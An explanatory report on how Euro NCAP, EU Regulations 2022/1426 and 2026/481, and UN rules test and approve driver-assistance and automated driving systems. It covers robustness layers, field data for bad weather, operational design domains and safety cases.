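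If every scenario has enough cells to choose from, frontal collisions alone require 129 runs per car. That count excludes repeats and the head-on scenarios, which Euro NCAP considers too dangerous for routine tests.

Random selection detects overstated cells more reliably across the whole programme than within one scenario. If a manufacturer has overstated one cell in ten, three random runs have only a 27% chance of revealing it. The 48 standard-range runs across the 16 pedestrian and cyclist scenarios have a more than 99% chance of revealing at least one overstated cell.

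If two of three runs in a scenario match the manufacturer's predictions, the car keeps 67% of its predicted standard-range score. If only one matches, it keeps 33% when the predictions came from an accepted simulation, but nothing when the manufacturer simply stated them. This gives manufacturers a reason to show how they reached their predictions.

If a run without a layer fails, the manufacturer can also pay for two more attempts, both of which must succeed. Under this rule, a car that matches its prediction in 90% of runs would pass about 98% of the time, and one that matches it in only half would still pass 62.5% of the time. The rule therefore protects good systems from bad luck but is also lenient towards erratic ones.

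### What happens when a layer fails

If a result with a layer is worse than the manufacturer predicted, the layer fails for that scenario. The laboratory repeats the run without the layer and leaves it out of the remaining standard-range runs. If the same layer fails in two scenarios with the same type of road user, such as a pedestrian, it is counted as failing in every scenario with that type.

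A car that fails a robustness layer loses the points for that layer but can keep its standard-range score. Ten layers apply when an adult crosses from the near side, each worth about 1% of the scenario's points, so a car could fail all ten and still earn about 90%. A car must earn at least half the standard-range points before it can earn any for robustness.

Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can achieve a moderate to good rating with limited robustness. They attribute this to introducing the scheme in stages, and expect later versions to give the layers more weight. Their early tests of four cars support that change. Some systems that had scored well in the basic scenario braked much less effectively after the testers added traffic cones or a parked car. The published results are qualitative, so they don't show how common such failures are.

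### Field data for perception layers

Of the ten layers for the near-side crossing, four concern the car's decisions and six concern perception: the type of target, its appearance, bad weather, sun glare, headlamp glare and roadside clutter. A manufacturer normally supports its claims for these six with field data from public roads. Euro NCAP can ask a laboratory to check clutter and headlamp glare on a track, but does not do so routinely.

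One reason is that the track rules exclude such weather by requiring no precipitation, visibility above 1 km and wind below 10 metres per second. If each laboratory waited for natural fog or low sun, cars would be tested in different conditions, and buyers could not compare the results. Palao and colleagues add that physical tests cannot yet assess some of these factors reliably for large numbers of cars.

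Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks a manufacturer for:

- the sensors, where they sit on the car, and features such as heating that keep them working
- the methods used to collect the evidence
- the distance driven, divided by road type, day and night, clear and cloudy sky, and dry, wet and snowy roads
- how often the system detected and correctly classified road users, and how often it braked for no good reason
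- at least three video clips, each 3 to 5 seconds long, for each claimed combination of layer and road user

The manufacturer also declares that the car's strategy for avoiding collisions remains the same in these conditions.

A manufacturer may leave out figures that are unavailable or commercially sensitive and offer other evidence instead. But clips of successful detections show little without the detection rate. If a system detects only one in five pedestrians in fog, the manufacturer would need 15 encounters, on average, to collect three such clips.

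The template also has no entries for rain intensity, fog density or the height of the sun. A thousand kilometres on "wet" roads could include cloudbursts or only drying asphalt, so the figure is hard to relate to an ODD. The template allows recordings made to train the detector as evidence, even though detectors usually perform better on images they have learned from than on new ones. But it puts these results in a separate column, so an assessor can give them less weight.

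Euro NCAP intends the figures to show whether each manufacturer has made reasonable efforts to validate its system, not to compare manufacturers. It accepts some loss of performance in bad weather as long as the function remains at least partly available. Points for the weather layer are therefore evidence that a manufacturer has tested its system in bad weather, but they do not establish a detection distance in fog.

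### Independence and cost

Manufacturers supply the evidence on which Euro NCAP judges them. Palao and colleagues accept that the programme is "not fully independent" in this respect, but they call the arrangement transitional and say that Euro NCAP is looking for alternatives.

Euro NCAP's right to order track tests is a useful safeguard for clutter and parked vehicles, which a laboratory can arrange exactly. It is much less useful for rain, fog and sun glare, for which the protocol provides no track tests. An outsider would also find the manufacturer's claims hardest to check in these conditions.

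The main argument against testing everything physically is cost. Repeating the three standard-range runs with each of the six perception layers would add 18 runs for the near-side crossing alone. Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025, and few weather facilities accept outside users.

Spot checks would be a cheaper compromise. Euro NCAP could pick one claimed weather condition for some cars and test it in a chamber with measured fog or rain. A failure would not be conclusive, because chamber weather doesn't fully match real weather, but manufacturers would know that their weather claims might be checked.

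Euro NCAP's scheme rates driver assistance for car buyers and does not approve automated driving. It tests every car in much the same conditions so that buyers can compare the scores, whereas the approval of an automated vehicle starts from the operational design domain (ODD) of that particular system.

### EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It is in force, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The regulation covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, vehicles that follow a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

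The manufacturer has to describe the ODD, explain how it selected its test scenarios, and list the methods and tools it used. The scenarios include normal traffic, critical situations and system failures. The regulation's examples of critical conditions include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system.

The system must not pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. So if the ODD includes rain at night, results from a dry track in daylight are not enough to support the comparison.

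The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed tests for valet parking in March 2026. They show how an approval test can follow the ODD:

- The manufacturer selects relevant scenarios from a list and adapts them to the ODD.
- The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria.
- The authority can also demand further scenarios that belong to the ODD.

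In one test, the vehicle must stop for the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The tester places this object in up to eight positions, including behind a curve, on a ramp and on the flat surface just beyond a ramp. The ramp positions test perception well because a change of slope can make a camera misjudge distance, but they would not apply to a car park without ramps.

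The manufacturer specifies the smallest relevant object. If it chose a standing child 1 metre tall, a pass would not show that the system could detect a crawling toddler. An authority could require an additional test with a smaller target if its assessors noticed the gap.

The new tests also prepare for wider use of fully automated vehicles, which EU rules limit to 1,500 registrations per type per year under the small-series scheme. The Commission plans to lift this limit for valet parking first. To help authorities in different countries apply the rules consistently, the Commission's Joint Research Centre has published guidance on them. JRC (2025) covers the tests that authorities run themselves and the ODD.

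### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving under different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 provides for countries that apply it to recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 takes effect through each country's domestic rules, as Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described before the vote.

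Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The notification by the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

Both texts give test procedures a smaller role than Euro NCAP does. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said they rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on three other things:

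- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks
- a safety case, which sets out why the vehicle is safe enough
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicle enters service

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing. A proposed amendment from June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every simulation tool. The same documentation would be useful for physical test environments such as fog halls.

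This approach can cover very different ODDs, from a rail-station shuttle to a motorway truck, without a separate set of tests for each. It also leaves more to assessors' judgement, so two authorities could disagree about the same fog test. The UN working group has been drafting guidance to reduce such differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* adds explanations and examples to the regulatory text, including the parts on ODDs and test environments. The working group expected a revised version at its September 2026 session.

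### Safety cases and the standards behind them

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument connecting the two. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address, including its ODD, but does not prescribe particular track tests or a pass mark. ISO 34502 gives a framework for evaluating safety through scenarios and treats difficulties of perception separately from those of traffic and vehicle control. A manufacturer can use both standards to organise its evidence, but neither is an approval in itself.

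For the military-base vehicle, part of a safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system reports pedestrians from at least 30 metres away in the densest fog in which it may drive. | Detection distances from repeated runs in artificial fog |
| The artificial fog is at least as difficult for the sensors as natural fog of the same density. | Recordings of the same dummy in both, with measurements of density and droplet size |
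| The system recognises real pedestrians at least as well as the dummy. | Recordings of people and the dummy from a parked vehicle |
| The vehicle does not drive in denser fog. | Tests at the ODD boundary and records from service |

The second and third claims let an assessor examine how well the test environment matches the ODD. If the developer submitted only the first row, ten successful runs with the fog machine might look convincing. An assessor who asked for evidence for the second claim would find that the fog had covered only 10 of the 30 metres.
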